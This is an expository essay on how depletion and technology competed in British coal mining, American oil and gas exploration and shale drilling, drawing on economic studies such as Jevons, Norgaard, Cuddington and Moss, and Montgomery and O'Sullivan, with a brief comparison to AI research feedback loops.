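In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons expected depletion to end Britain's industrial growth within a century by making coal more expensive. He did not think the coal would run out, and called the mines "literally inexhaustible". But British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year, so mines would have to go deeper. He calculated that an average depth of 2,000 feet would more than double the price of coal, and thought industry could not bear a second doubling. Manufacturing would then move to countries with cheaper coal.

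Jevons also argued that better engines would not save coal, because economical engines make steam power cheaper and people then use more of it. Crafts's figures fit this argument, with British steam power rising from 35,000 horsepower in 1800 to about 2 million in 1870. Even at 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, compared with Watt's 12.5, running every engine of 1870 for an hour would have burned more than 20 times as much coal as in 1800. Cheaper power was only one reason for that growth, but more efficient engines did not reduce the total coal burned.

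If British coal output had grown at 3.5% a year, it would have risen from 95 million tons in 1865 to nearly 500 million by 1913 and 2.6 billion by 1961. Actual output peaked in 1913 at about 300 million tons and had fallen to about 200 million by 1961. Two royal commissions treated the large projections as a failed prediction. A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition of Jevons's book, objected that Jevons had extended the trend to show that it could not last. By then growth had slowed to about 2% a year.

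Jevons was right that growth would slow and coal would become more expensive, but wrong about the effect on Britain, which lost its industrial lead but stayed prosperous. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) attributes the peak in coal production to several causes, including geology, rising mining costs, slow innovation, foreign competition and a slump around the First World War. Users also adapted. Between 1924 and 1935, British industry became efficient enough to use 28% less coal than it otherwise would have. Oil replaced coal in ships and later in many other uses, though Jevons had dismissed petroleum as scarcer than coal.

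### Why output per worker fell

British mines raised their output after 1865 mostly by hiring more workers. The workforce grew from 315,000 to 1.13 million by 1913, while output per hour of work fell from about 0.14 tons to 0.11, by Resilience's calculation. Output per worker rose until the early 1880s and fell over the next three decades, a decline that historians have blamed on several causes.

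One explanation is that miners had to work deeper and thinner seams, and in old mines they also had to haul the coal further underground and maintain longer tunnels. Output per worker levelled off at about the same time in Germany, France and Belgium, where mines were also getting deeper, so a cause common to all four countries is more convincing than one peculiar to Britain. In Germany's Ruhr coalfield, the average depth rose from 134 metres in 1850 to 523 in 1913.

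Slow mechanisation is another possible explanation. Workable coal-cutting machines existed before 1880, yet in 1913 they cut only 8.5% of British coal. Mine owners and engineers were conservative, inspectors distrusted electricity underground, and electrical manufacturers had easier customers elsewhere. In the United States, where the seams were easier to work, machines cut 55% of the coal by 1915. But machines cut less than 3% of the coal in the Ruhr, and German output per worker was almost identical to Britain's before the war. So a lack of cutting machines cannot explain why Germany caught up, though it may explain why neither country did better.

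Shorter hours reduced output per worker, especially after a law limiting miners to eight hours a day took effect in 1909. They cannot explain most of the fall in output per hour, although shorter shifts for haulage workers could have contributed by delaying the men at the coal face. Inexperience may also have lowered output, because a workforce that more than tripled must have included many new recruits, who cut less coal. Its effect is hard to measure without records of how long each man had worked.

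One theory held that miners worked less when wages rose. Treble's *Productivity and effort* (2001) tested this with records of individual workers at one mine and found that, in the short run, higher wage rates led them to put in more effort. Earlier studies had gone wrong by overlooking the quality of the seam, which was correlated with wage rates. Gemmell and Wardley's *Output, Productivity and Wages in the British Coal Industry Before 1914* (1996) also explains the link between high wages and low productivity in Durham without assuming that miners preferred leisure.

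Greasley (1990), in *Fifty Years of Coal-mining Productivity*, concludes that no single cause can explain the industry's productivity record, and shows that the decline in productivity reversed between the wars. Closing the worst mines helped, but so did machines that the industry could have used earlier. Harder seams probably started the decline and slow mechanisation let it continue, much as American copper productivity stagnated while lawsuits delayed the spread of flotation.

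### Why there was no runaway growth

Coal was a small part of the cost of mining coal. In the accounts that Clark and Jacks collected, the coal burned in pumping engines and supplied to miners made up between 7% and 8% of total costs in the north-east before 1830, and just under 4% in Britain in 1871. Labour was more than 40% and capital about 20%. If coal's share was 7%, replacing every Newcomen engine with a Watt engine would have cut the cost of a ton by 4% at most.

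The same share limits how much the loop could magnify other improvements. Suppose a better method lets a mine produce a ton with 10% less of everything, including coal for the pumps. At the old coal price, the ton costs 10% less. The mine's own fuel then becomes cheaper too, which lowers the cost a little further, and repeated rounds of this bring the total saving to 10.7%. The deep pits would have flooded without pumps, but the pumps' fuel was such a small part of the cost of coal that making it cheaper could not lower the total much.

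Most of the other costs did not fall with the price of coal. Hewers cut the coal with picks, and the mines had to pay them more than double a farm worker's wage to attract them from farms. Their pay rose from about 17.5 pence a day in the 1740s to 58.6 in the 1860s.

Cheap coal also gave engineers less reason to improve engines. Jevons observed that where coal was cheap, a simple, wasteful engine was more profitable than an efficient but expensive one. He also observed that the best engines on land were in Cornwall, which mined tin and copper and paid high prices for coal. Arthur Woolf developed high-pressure engines there early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills did not find high pressure worthwhile until after a better boiler was invented in the 1840s. The yearly cost of steam power in the mills was the same in 1830 as in 1800. In this part of the loop, expensive coal therefore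 did more than cheap coal to improve engines.

Coal was also part of a wider feedback loop in the rest of the economy. It helped make iron cheap, iron was used to build railways and engines, and railways carried coal to new customers. An account of the mines alone leaves out these gains. But this loop was slow. Crafts estimates that stationary steam engines added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.14 points between 1870 and 1910. Steam, including railways and steamships, had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention.

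People also had to make every improvement, since coal could power a pump but not design a better one. AI that does AI research, by contrast, would be designing its own successor.

### Energy return on investment

One way to measure a loop like this is energy return on investment (EROI), the energy obtained divided by the energy used to obtain it. A fuel with an EROI below 1 cannot power its own extraction. If coal made up 7% of mining costs, British mines used roughly one ton for every fourteen they raised, which suggests an EROI of about 14. This estimate is rough because it counts coal burned in miners' fireplaces and leaves out the energy used to make iron and feed horses. Still, it suggests that something other than a shortage of energy limited the loop.

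Guilford, Hall and colleagues (2011), in *A New Long Term Assessment of Energy Return on Investment (EROI)*, calculated the ratio for American oil and gas. They counted fuel and electricity used by the industry directly, and estimated the energy that went into its equipment and supplies from what it spent on them. Some of their results are:

| Year | EROI of finding oil and gas | EROI of producing oil and gas |
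|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,229 | 16 |
| 1954 | 61 | 24 |
| 1972 | 12 | 20 |
| 1982 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 2002 | 9 | 15 |
| 2007 | 5 | 11 |

They report that the return on finding fell from about 1200:1 to 5:1. The return on production stayed at about 20:1 until 1972 and had fallen to about 11:1 by 2007. They conclude that depletion has outweighed technology.

The fall in the ratio for finding oil is less dramatic than it looks. Guilford and colleagues had no figures for the energy used in exploration, so they assumed it was always 16% of the industry's total, based on spending between 1992 and 2006. But the industry's total energy use rises when it pumps more oil, even if it explores no more. Its output grew 14-fold between 1919 and 2007, so much of the 21-fold increase in their estimate of exploration energy may reflect pumping. The nearly 12-fold fall in yearly discoveries does not depend on that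 assumption. Most of the fall in the ratio also came early. It was down to 5.5 by 1977 and then moved between 3.4 and 9.7 with no clear trend.

The production figures are more reliable, but they reflect how hard companies were drilling as well as how good the deposits were. Returns were lowest in 1982, when drilling peaked after the price rises of the 1970s, and recovered when drilling fell. High prices bring poor prospects into use, as Tilton argued for copper. The estimate of the energy used to make equipment is also uncertain. It assumes 14 megajoules per 2005 dollar spent, so if rigs become more expensive during a boom, the estimate rises even if they took no more energy to build. Equipment and supplies made up 70% of the energy input in 2007. A separate calculation by two of the co-authors, which treats capital spending differently and fills gaps in the fuel data, gives 12:1 for that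 year.

EROI leaves out labour and research, and it counts capital only as the energy used to make it. An oil field could have an excellent energy return and still lose money, since EROI does not include the dollar cost of finding the oil. When the ratio is high, a large change in it also makes little difference to the surplus. A fall from 20:1 to 11:1 reduces the share of energy left for other uses only from 95% to 91%. Above all, EROI does not show how people use the surplus. British mines had energy to spare, but most of it heated homes and ran other industries, and none of it could replace the men at the coal face until machines could cut coal.

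### The three questions

Coal became cheaper in London, but its real price at the pithead rose by nearly half between the 1740s and the 1860s. Productivity in the mines rose slightly over that period, so improvements in technique slightly more than offset any depletion. From the 1880s to 1913, depletion outweighed improvements in technique. American oil and gas producers used roughly twice as much energy per unit of output in 2007 as in 1954.

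The expansion of British coal depended heavily on inputs from outside the industry. Farm workers moved into the mines, growing cities bought the coal, and many of the best improvements to the engines came from Cornish metal mining. After 1880 the industry needed ever more workers for each additional ton.

Coal from a drained pit fuelled the pumps that drained it further, so the gains supplied part of the next round of inputs. No copper mine had such a direct loop. But the loop returned only energy, which was a small part of what mining the next ton required, and the labour and inventions had to come from elsewhere.

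## Oil and gas before shale: the cost of finding new reserves

Oil companies decide where to drill based on money rather than energy. They usually use the finding cost, which is exploration and development spending per unit of new oil or gas reserves. Depletion shows up first in this cost, because most remaining prospects are ones that earlier drillers rejected or could not reach. Economists have tried to estimate how much depletion raised finding costs, and how much technology lowered them, during the decades before hydraulic fracturing opened up America's shale.

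Drilling accounts for most of the cost of finding oil and gas, according to Cuddington and Moss's *Technological Change, Depletion and the U.S. Petroleum Industry* (1998). A smaller share goes to deciding where to drill, mainly through seismic surveys, in which crews send vibrations into the ground and use the echoes to map the rock layers. A company can therefore lower its finding cost by drilling fewer dry holes, drilling each hole more cheaply, or finding more oil with each successful well.

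Adelman (1997), in *What do recent N. Sea unit cost changes mean?*, objects that the popular estimates of finding cost per barrel of oil equivalent "make no sense", because they divide all spending on exploration and development by all additions to reserves, and add gas to oil. Timing is also a problem, since a company may explore this year and book the reserves several years later. Cuddington and Moss avoid part of the trouble by treating oil and gas separately and leaving out gas that comes up with oil. They also exclude revisions to old reserve estimates, because a higher price can raise an estimate without a new discovery. They still had to divide joint spending between oil and gas, and concede that any such division is somewhat arbitrary.

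### Two trends that rise together

In 1988 the economist John Livernois raised a more basic objection, which Cuddington and Moss quote. Depletion and technology both build up over time, so an equation that includes both has two trends that look almost the same. He concluded that economists could at best estimate their combined net effect.

In the extraction formula, the exponent d represents the effect of depletion on cost and a represents the effect of research. Suppose cumulative extraction and cumulative research both grow by 5% a year and the unit cost rises by 1% a year. Then d minus a must be 0.2, but the data can't determine either exponent separately. If d is 0.3 and a is 0.1, costs would have risen by 1.5% a year without new research. If d is 2.2 and a is 2.0, they would have risen by 11% a year. Both pairs fit the record perfectly, but research lowered annual cost growth by only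 0.5 percentage points in the first case, compared with 10 in the second.

An economist can tell the two cases apart only if extraction and research sometimes grow at different rates. Cumulative totals make this difficult, because even a record year adds little to a sum built up over decades.

Cumulative extraction is also an ambiguous measure. Cuddington and Moss use cumulative additions to reserves to represent depletion, which they expect to raise costs. But they point out that drillers also learn from experience, so the variable measures the effect of depletion minus that of learning. Long-range energy models often use a similar total to represent learning instead. In a common approach that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) trace to work by Rogner, continued extraction makes future oil, gas and coal cheaper because producers learn as they go.

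### Measuring the deposits

One way around Livernois's objection is to measure how much worse the deposits have become, estimate what that should have cost, and credit technology with the difference. Norgaard (1975), in *Resource Scarcity and New Technology in U.S. Petroleum Development*, did this for onshore U.S. wells between 1939 and 1968, using census data and industry surveys. Dry holes rose from 16% to 43% of wells, and average depth doubled from 2,300 to 4,600 feet. Drilling also shifted from states such as Texas, Kansas and California towards places where the rock was harder to drill or the sites were harder to reach.

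He estimated how each change affected cost. For depth, he compared wells drilled in the same year across up to 18 areas to see how steeply cost rose with depth. He then calculated what one year's wells would have cost at another year's depths. For location, he calculated what each year's wells would have cost in the places where companies drilled in an earlier or later year. For dry holes, he added their cost to the cost of the successful wells.

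| Change between 1939 and 1968 | Effect on the real cost of a successful well |
|---|---|
| Harder or less accessible formations | +70% |
| Deeper wells | +45% |
| More dry holes | +35% |
| All three combined | +233% |
| Actual change in cost | +64% |

Together, the three effects would have multiplied the cost of a well by about 3.33 (1.70 × 1.45 × 1.35). The actual cost rose by a factor of 1.64, which is 0.49 of that, so better technique and cheaper inputs cut the cost of a well of given difficulty roughly in half. Depletion still outweighed these savings, because it had made wells more than three times as difficult.

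Livernois's later objection does not apply to Norgaard's method, which did not have to separate two trends. But Norgaard measured technology as a residual, so his figure also includes the effect of cheaper steel and fuel and any error in his estimates of depletion. The location effect is the least reliable of those estimates. For 1963 to 1968 he had data for 28 areas as well as for 18, and the finer division made the estimated effect for oil wells more than two and a half times as large. He scaled up his estimates for earlier years to match. Because the actual cost stays the same, any increase in estimated depletion also increases the estimate of technology.

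The larger weakness is that he counted wells rather than barrels. A well into a small pool counts as one success, just like a well into the giant East Texas field. The industry was moving to smaller deposits at the time, so his figures leave out that part of depletion.

In *Technological change and depletion in offshore oil and gas*, Managi, Opaluch and colleagues (2004) also measured the deposits, but field by field. They had records of 933 Gulf of Mexico fields from 1947 to 1998, including every well and platform. Their method, data envelopment analysis, compares each field with the best performers that used similar inputs. They compared fields only at the same age, because a field's output rises to a peak and then declines for years whatever the state of technology.

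The analysis has several versions. The basic one counts what companies put in (wells, platforms, drilling distance) and what came out, so it measures net productivity, including the effects of depletion. Another also accounts for field size, water depth, rock porosity and the share of the Gulf's oil and gas already extracted. The difference between the two results is the estimate of depletion.

Net productivity fell by about 17% between 1947 and 1970. It hardly changed between 1970 and 1982, when some people called the Gulf "The Dead Sea", and then rose by about a third over the rest of the period. The net gain over the half-century was only about 11%, or 0.2% a year. Three-dimensional seismic surveys, horizontal drilling and deepwater rigs drove the recovery. By late 1999, fields under more than 1,000 feet of water were producing more oil than all the shallower fields in the Gulf.

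The move into deep water counts as depletion, because companies went there after using up the easier sites and found it harder to work in. But deep water also held larger fields, some of which produced faster than any earlier field in the Gulf. Better rigs therefore lowered the cost of working poor prospects and also gave companies access to new, good ones.

Field records address Livernois's objection better than national totals do. Fields developed in the same year, with the same technology available, can differ greatly in size and water depth, so researchers can see the effect of those differences without comparing different years. But the share of the Gulf's oil already extracted is the same for every field in a given year and rises over time as technology improves, so its effect is still hard to separate from that of technology.

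A more serious weakness is that Managi and colleagues counted most inputs by number, not price. A deep-water platform counts the same as a shallow-water one with room for as many wells, however much more it cost to build. They note that companies were drilling fewer wells from fewer, larger platforms, which counts as a saving of inputs in their figures even where it did not save money. According to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Finding Costs by Region for FRS Companies*, the large companies it covers spent $63.71 offshore in the United States for each barrel of oil equivalent they added to reserves in 2004 to 2006, compared with $11.34 onshore, in 2006 dollars. Those figures come from a later boom, but they are a reason not to treat a rise in physical productivity as a fall in cost.

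### Measuring the technology

The alternative is a measure of technology that does not simply rise with time. Economists often use research spending or patents. Cuddington and Moss rejected both because many projects and patents fail, successful ones may take decades to reach the field, and some of the oil industry's best tools came from elsewhere, such as remotely operated underwater vehicles from the marine industry.

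They counted technologies in the year when each came into widespread commercial use. They took 89 for the years up to 1965 from an industry study and identified another 116 up to 1990, mainly from two trade journals. The list includes digital processing of seismic data (1965) and three-dimensional seismic surveys (1981). The yearly count was uneven, with twelve new technologies in 1972 but only one in 1980. This unevenness is useful because it makes the technology measure easier to distinguish from a steady trend.

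They then related the average cost of finding American gas and oil from 1967 to 1990 to the number of technologies in use, the reserves added that year, and the total added in earlier years, which stood for depletion. They used the resulting equations to simulate what would have happened if no new technology had come into use after 1973 and companies had still added the same reserves each year.

| Yearly change in real finding cost | Actual | Simulated with progress | Simulated with technology frozen after 1973 |
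|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, 1970–89 | +2.3% | +2.7% | +22.1% |
| Crude oil, 1969–88 | +0.7% | −0.4% | +0.7% |

These figures come from the 1998 working paper, a version of which was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2001. Managi and colleagues summarise the 2001 version as finding that technology had offset depletion. For gas, the working paper supports a slightly weaker claim, since the real cost still rose by more than half over the 19 years.

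The simulated increase of 22.1% a year for gas is an estimate of what finding the same gas with old tools would have cost, assuming the equation still holds so far from anything that happened. It should not be taken as a forecast. Compounded over 19 years, it means a 44-fold increase in cost, and companies would have stopped looking for most of that gas long before then. Cuddington and Moss warn that reserve additions might have followed a very different path without new technology.

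The equation is also open to doubt because its result depends on an assumption about diminishing returns. In the version behind the table, every new technology lowers the finding cost by the same percentage. If each new technology instead lowers it by a smaller percentage than the one before, neither technology nor depletion has a statistically significant effect on the finding cost of gas. The authors prefer the first version because roughly three-quarters of the main technologies improved an existing tool rather than adding a new kind. But with only 24 years of national figures, the estimated effects of technology and depletion depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which is close to what Livernois had warned about.

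They also tried a method designed for series that trend over time, which guards against mistaking unrelated trends for related ones. The estimated effect of technology was again larger for gas than for oil. This makes the link between the variables more credible, though no method can make up for a lack of variation in the data.

The evidence for an effect of technology is much weaker for crude oil. The estimated effect was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no effect. Actual costs rose 0.7% a year, the same rate as in the simulation that held technology constant. The Prudhoe Bay discovery in Alaska made 1970 so unusual that the equation needed a separate term for that year.

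Oil costs fell in the later 1980s, but not necessarily because of technology. Cuddington and Moss cite an earlier analysis by Adelman covering 1984 to 1989. He argued that gas had become cheaper to develop at any given level of activity, while oil had become cheaper because companies cut back on expensive projects, moving down the existing cost curve. This is the reverse of Tilton's explanation for copper.

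Oil economists call this retreat to the best prospects highgrading. Fagan (1997) allowed for it in *Resource Depletion and Technical Change*, a study of 27 large American oil producers from 1977 to 1994. She fitted a translog cost function, which lets the effect of each influence on cost vary with the others, and adjusted for changes in input prices. She estimates that by 1994 technical change was lowering finding costs by 15% a year onshore and 18% offshore. Depletion raised them by an average of 7% a year onshore and 12% offshore.

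The rates for technology and depletion are not directly comparable, although they seem to show technology far ahead. The technology rates describe the end of the period, after years of acceleration, while the depletion rates are averages over the whole period. According to Managi and colleagues, the estimates put depletion ahead until 1989 and technology ahead only in the last five years. Figures for separate companies help with Livernois's problem, because companies use up their prospects at different speeds. They help less with measuring the effect of technology, since large companies could buy much the same new tools at about the same time. The 27 large producers also don't represent the small independent firms that explore for oil.

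*The tug-of-war between resource depletion and technological change* (Lindholt) again measures technology by research spending, but covers eight regions of the world from 1981 to 2009. It models the cost of finding oil as a function of cumulative research spending and cumulative production, the same two quantities as in the extraction formula. Both had significant effects in every region. In almost all regions, technology more than offset depletion until about the mid-1990s, but depletion outweighed technology over the last decade of the period.

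The extraction formula suggests two possible reasons for such a reversal. One is that cumulative research began to grow more slowly relative to cumulative production while the exponents a and d stayed constant. The industry would then resemble the hypothetical mine whose funders lost interest, and more research would restore technology's lead. The other is that the exponents changed, because the remaining oil was harder to find or because each doubling of research had come to yield less. More research money would then achieve less than it used to.

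Comparing regions gives Lindholt some of the variation that a national series lacks, because some regions used up their oil faster than others. But research spending has all the faults that Cuddington and Moss list, including the long and uncertain delay before a project affects costs. The later years also included a boom. In the Energy Information Administration's table, the average worldwide finding cost rose 51%, from $11.38 a barrel in 2003–05 to $17.23 in 2004–06. The averages share two years, so the whole increase comes from replacing 2003 with 2006. Prospects do not get that much worse so quickly, and more expensive rigs and crews probably account for much of the rise. Lindholt acknowledges that changes in input prices may have caused cyclical swings in finding costs, but a boom lasting much of a decade is hard to distinguish from a trend.

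### Changes of lead

The disagreement among these results is partly a matter of dates. Managi, Opaluch and colleagues (2005), in *Technological change and petroleum exploration in the Gulf of Mexico*, add a separate analysis of exploration, in which depletion dominated the first two decades but technology had offset it by the end of the half-century. Put together, the studies that report a change of lead look like this:

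| Study | What it covers | Depletion ahead | Technology ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norgaard | Successful onshore US wells | 1939–58 and 1963–68 | 1958–63 |
| Managi and colleagues | Gulf of Mexico, production | 1947–70 | From about 1982 to 1998 |
| Managi and colleagues | Gulf of Mexico, exploration | First two decades after 1947 | 1947–98 as a whole |
| Fagan | 27 large US producers | Until 1989 | 1989–94 |
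| Lindholt | Eight world regions | Last decade before 2009 | 1981 to the mid-1990s |

Norgaard's estimates show that five years of data can be a poor guide to whether technology will keep outrunning depletion. Between 1958 and 1963, technology offset all of the effect of depletion, and the real cost of a successful well fell by about 6%. Over the next five years, technology offset almost none of it, and the cost rose by 21%, almost exactly as much as the worsening of the deposits alone would have raised it.

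Forecasters have been wrong in both directions by assuming that recent trends would continue. One forecast cited by Managi and colleagues used data from 1970 to 1988 to predict that oil output from the Gulf would fall steadily from 1989 to 2000. Output from federal offshore waters instead rose throughout those years, and in 2000 it was about two-thirds higher than in 1988. Cuddington and Moss projected that gas finding costs would keep falling until 2010 if new technologies and discoveries continued at their usual rate. But the finding cost for American onshore oil and gas together rose by 61% between 2003–05 and 2004–06. Although the comparison is imperfect, because their projection covered only gas and a boom distorts the later figures, it shows little sign of the steady decline they projected.

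The choice of first and last year matters even when no forecast is made. Lindholt's period starts in 1981, near the top of a drilling boom, when rigs and crews were expensive. Costs were likely to fall from there whatever happened to technology. His period ends after another boom, so its final costs were likely to look high. Fagan's period starts before the first boom peaked and ends well after it was over.

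Physical data from the Gulf still suggest that the improvement after 1982 was real. The number of wells and the distance drilled do not increase just because rig rents rise, so a boom and slump in prices cannot directly create a gain of a third in output per unit of input. The figures may overstate the gain by giving too little weight to deep-water platforms, but new techniques clearly account for some of it.

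Even for the same years, whether technology outpaced depletion depends on what an economist measures. In the 1980s, depletion outpaced technology among the American companies Fagan studied, but the reverse was true in almost all of Lindholt's regions. Explorers had already drilled the United States very heavily, which may explain some of the difference, and Fagan and Lindholt also measured technology differently. For gas, Managi and colleagues cite Cleveland and Kaufmann, who concluded that depletion had outweighed technology in exploration across the 48 contiguous American states from 1943 to 1991. This conclusion and Cuddington and Moss's apparently opposite result can both be true if technology prevented most of a very large increase in cost but the cost still rose.

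*Exploration and Development of U.S. Oil and Gas Fields, 1955-2002* uses state-level data to show that scarcity had more influence than technology on how many wells companies drilled over time. It calls these scarcity effects "Hotelling" effects, after the economist Harold Hotelling, who showed in 1931 how the owner of a limited stock should spread its use over time. This finding does not establish that depletion raised the cost of a barrel more than technology lowered it, because an industry with few prospects left may drill less every year while it gets better at drilling.

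### The three questions

The cost of finding oil and gas fell at times, but not steadily over longer periods. Successful American wells became 64% more expensive between 1939 and 1968, and the cost of finding American gas rose by 2.3% a year between 1970 and 1989. Finding costs for American oil companies then fell steeply until 1994, after which depletion again raised costs faster than technology lowered them in most of the world's oil regions.

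The gains relied heavily on growing inputs from outside. Cuddington and Moss list 32 separate ways that exploration and drilling used computers, which were invented outside the oil industry. Customers also paid for much of the drilling boom through higher prices in the 1970s, including the generous prices that a 1978 law allowed for deep gas. Lindholt's estimates tie technical progress to accumulated research, which companies had to keep adding to. Fagan found that technical change led companies to use more labour relative to other inputs, both onshore and offshore.

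Some of the gains helped produce later ones, mostly through know-how. In 1939 crews had little experience with deep drilling, having drilled only a few wells to 10,000 feet. By 1968 they had drilled many, and Norgaard found that over those years progress had, on the whole, lowered the cost of deep wells more than that of shallow ones. In the Gulf, Managi and colleagues attribute about twice as much of the productivity gain to learning by doing as to identifiable new technologies, though they measured learning as whatever their index of innovations could not explain. This loop was closer to research than the one in British coal, because drilling taught people how to drill better. But the same drilling used up prospects, which made the next well harder. Companies also still had to pay for rigs and seismic crews, and neither study traced how much of that money came from earlier savings.

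## American shale: oil output after the 1970 peak

The studies of finding cost all end by 2009, when American oil companies were just beginning to reverse a decline in output that had lasted almost forty years. Many people had thought the decline was permanent, partly because a geologist had predicted so accurately when it would start.

### Hubbert's forecast

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, the chief geology consultant at Shell's research company, plotted American crude oil output against time. The area under such a curve equals the total oil produced. Output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, so an estimate of how much oil the country will ever produce determines the area under the whole curve.

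Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, of which it had already produced 52.5 billion. Output was still rising, so the peak lay ahead, but he had to leave enough oil for a long decline because old fields empty slowly. Almost the only curve that fitted peaked in about 1965. Adding 50 billion barrels, as much as eight fields the size of East Texas, delayed the peak only to about 1970. Five years of output at around 3 billion barrels a year uses just 15 billion barrels, so most of the extra oil made the decline slower.

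American output peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* reports that Hubbert's larger estimate of total recoverable oil implied a peak of 8.2 million that year, so he predicted the right year but too low a level. He was also somewhat lucky with the year, because AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, describes the extra 50 billion barrels in that estimate as an arbitrary addition. Without them, his predicted peak came five years too early.

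American oil output fell from an average of 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008, despite a partial recovery when Alaskan oil reached the market. It then rose to 13.7 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 1970.

Hubbert's mistake was in his estimate of total recoverable oil, which counted only what companies could recover with 1950s methods. He expected recovery from old fields to improve, but too slowly to move the peak. Illinois, one of his own examples, pointed to a bigger risk, that new technology could raise output again after a long decline. Glacial debris hides most of the rock there, and explorers took about five years to find nearly everything they could from surface clues. Output then fell for 25 years. Seismic exploration began in 1937 and lifted output to a second, much higher peak. Output in the United States as a whole has now followed the same pattern.

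Hubbert counted a trillion barrels in American oil shale separately from crude oil. Oil shale contains solid organic matter that producers must heat to make oil. The recent boom came from tight oil, which is already liquid but sits in shale and other dense rock that barely lets it flow.

### Two old techniques

A vertical well through a layer of shale 100 feet thick touches 100 feet of it. To touch more, a crew drills down to the layer and gradually curves the well until it runs horizontally. A horizontal section, or lateral, two miles long touches more than 10,000 feet of the shale.

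Even after drilling, oil cannot reach the well until hydraulic fracturing opens a path. A crew seals off one stretch of the lateral at a time and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high enough pressure to crack the rock. When the pressure drops, the sand holds the cracks open and oil flows through them. The industry calls this completing the well, and it can happen months after drilling.

Drillers completed a horizontal well in Texas in 1929, and engineers fractured a gas well for the first time in 1947, in Kansas. Companies did not combine horizontal drilling and fracturing profitably in shale until the early 2000s, more than fifty years after both had been tried.

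The federal government paid for some of the early work on shale. Its Eastern Gas Shales Project began mapping shales and testing ways to fracture them in 1976, and in 1986 the Department of Energy helped fund a horizontal shale well in West Virginia with fractures at several points. A tax credit from 1980 rewarded companies for producing gas from difficult rock. But the method that made shale profitable came from trial and error in one gas field, the Barnett Shale in Texas. George Mitchell's company began drilling there in 1981, and only in the late 1990s did its engineers find that a cheap fluid, mostly water, worked better than the thick gels they had been using. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and added horizontal drilling. Other companies then used both techniques to produce oil, notably in the Bakken formation of North Dakota.

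Rising oil and gas prices in the 2000s made these experiments worth paying for, but high prices alone were not enough. Oil was also very expensive around 1980, and nobody produced much of it from shale then.

### Better methods or better rock?

Shale companies first learned to drill faster. By 2014 they had drilled more than 60,000 wells, but the output of a typical new well had changed little from year to year, especially in mature areas such as the Bakken, according to the consultancy Rystad's analysis in World Pipelines' *Shale companies*. The price of oil then halved, and output per new well rose strongly. This looked like rapid technical progress under pressure, much like the revival of American copper mining in the 1980s.

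A new well can produce more than last year's without better technique, because it is bigger, with a longer lateral and more sand, or because it is in better rock. Suppose wells in the best part of a field start at 1,000 barrels a day and wells elsewhere start at 400. A company that divides its drilling equally gets an average of 700. If low prices lead it to drill 90% of its wells in the best part, the average rises to 940, a gain of 34% with no change in method. Once the best sites are gone, the average drops to 400, even though the method is still the same.

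Montgomery and O'Sullivan (2017), in *Spatial variability of tight oil well productivity and the impact of technology*, tried to measure how much of the real gain was of this kind. They compared five statistical models using data from nearly 4,000 wells drilled over 42 months in the Bakken and the neighbouring Three Forks formation. Three of the models followed industry practice, which either ignores location or allows for it only coarsely, for instance by giving each area its own average. But shale can vary a great deal over short distances, so if companies move to better spots within an area, the extra oil shows up in a coarse model as a gain from technology.

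The other two models came from earth science, where researchers use them to estimate snow depth between measuring points, for example. One of them, regression-kriging, predicts a well's output from its design, then adjusts the prediction based on how nearby wells have performed, giving the closest wells the most weight. With location measured this finely, half of the gain in average output per well came from where companies drilled. According to Travers in *Predicting productivity*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) relied on one of the coarser models for its long-term forecasts, so those forecasts were probably too optimistic about technology.

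The estimate that location explains half of the gains applies to one region over three and a half years, and it may overstate the effect of location. Neighbouring wells often belong to the same company, so in a model fitted to neighbouring wells, the effect of a company's skill can appear to be the effect of good rock. Better technique does not explain all of the other half, because using more sand and pipe in a well also raises output, at greater expense. *Unravelling the US Shale Productivity Gains*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, takes a more favourable view of the industry but is compatible with these results. It accepts that the move to the best areas was important but argues that this move cannot explain all of the gains.

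When people can shift their effort to easier targets, raw productivity overstates technical progress. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy describes the remedy as subtracting all other causes of higher productivity before crediting technology. High prices have the opposite effect, because they make poorer rock worth working, as Tilton argued for copper. Raw productivity can therefore rise in a slump and fall in a boom even if technique improves at a steady rate. The same distortions apply wherever people choose what to work on, including AI research.

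### Fewer rigs and longer wells

More recent figures have the same problem. The number of rigs drilling in the 48 contiguous states fell from 750 in December 2022 to 517 in October 2025, yet crude output there reached a record 11.4 million barrels a day in July 2025. In an analysis reported by BOE Report (2025), the EIA gave three reasons: companies were concentrating on the most productive areas, drilling longer laterals and completing wells more efficiently. The first is a change of location, and the second is partly a change in well size.

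Longer wells have greatly increased output per well in the Permian Basin of west Texas and New Mexico, which produces about half of American crude. According to EIA's *Longer wells boost Permian crude oil and natural gas production* (2026), the average new lateral, the horizontal part of a well, grew from 6,149 feet in 2015 to 10,867 feet in 2025. Even if output per foot had stayed the same, the average new well would produce 77% more. Longer laterals do save money, because one vertical hole can serve three miles of shale, but they save much less than the rise in output per well suggests.

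The basin's combined output of oil and gas rose by 284% over the same decade, from 2.9 million to 11.2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day. That total comes from wells of every age, so dividing it by the feet drilled in a year would not give the yield of a new foot. Some evidence suggests that this yield has been falling. In 2023 the data company Enverus attributed a large cut in its count of good drilling sites to falling well productivity and higher costs, Hart Energy reported. Wells can also drain oil from their neighbours. Enverus' *Permian Basin* warns that wells in one layer may recover only half as much oil if the adjacent rock has already been heavily drained. This raises the break-even price, the oil price at which a well covers its costs, from the low $40s a barrel to the mid $50s or more.

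Shale companies also have to keep drilling to hold output level, because a horizontal well's output falls faster than a vertical well's. Between 2010 and 2024, new wells generally more than made up for these declines, according to an EIA analysis summarised in the Oil & Gas Journal. But as total output grows, so does the yearly loss that new wells must replace.

### How many good sites are left?

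Analysts measure what remains by counting the undrilled sites that would break even at a given oil price. In one respect this count is a better guide to depletion than reserves are, because a higher oil price does not directly add to the number of sites that break even at $50 a barrel.

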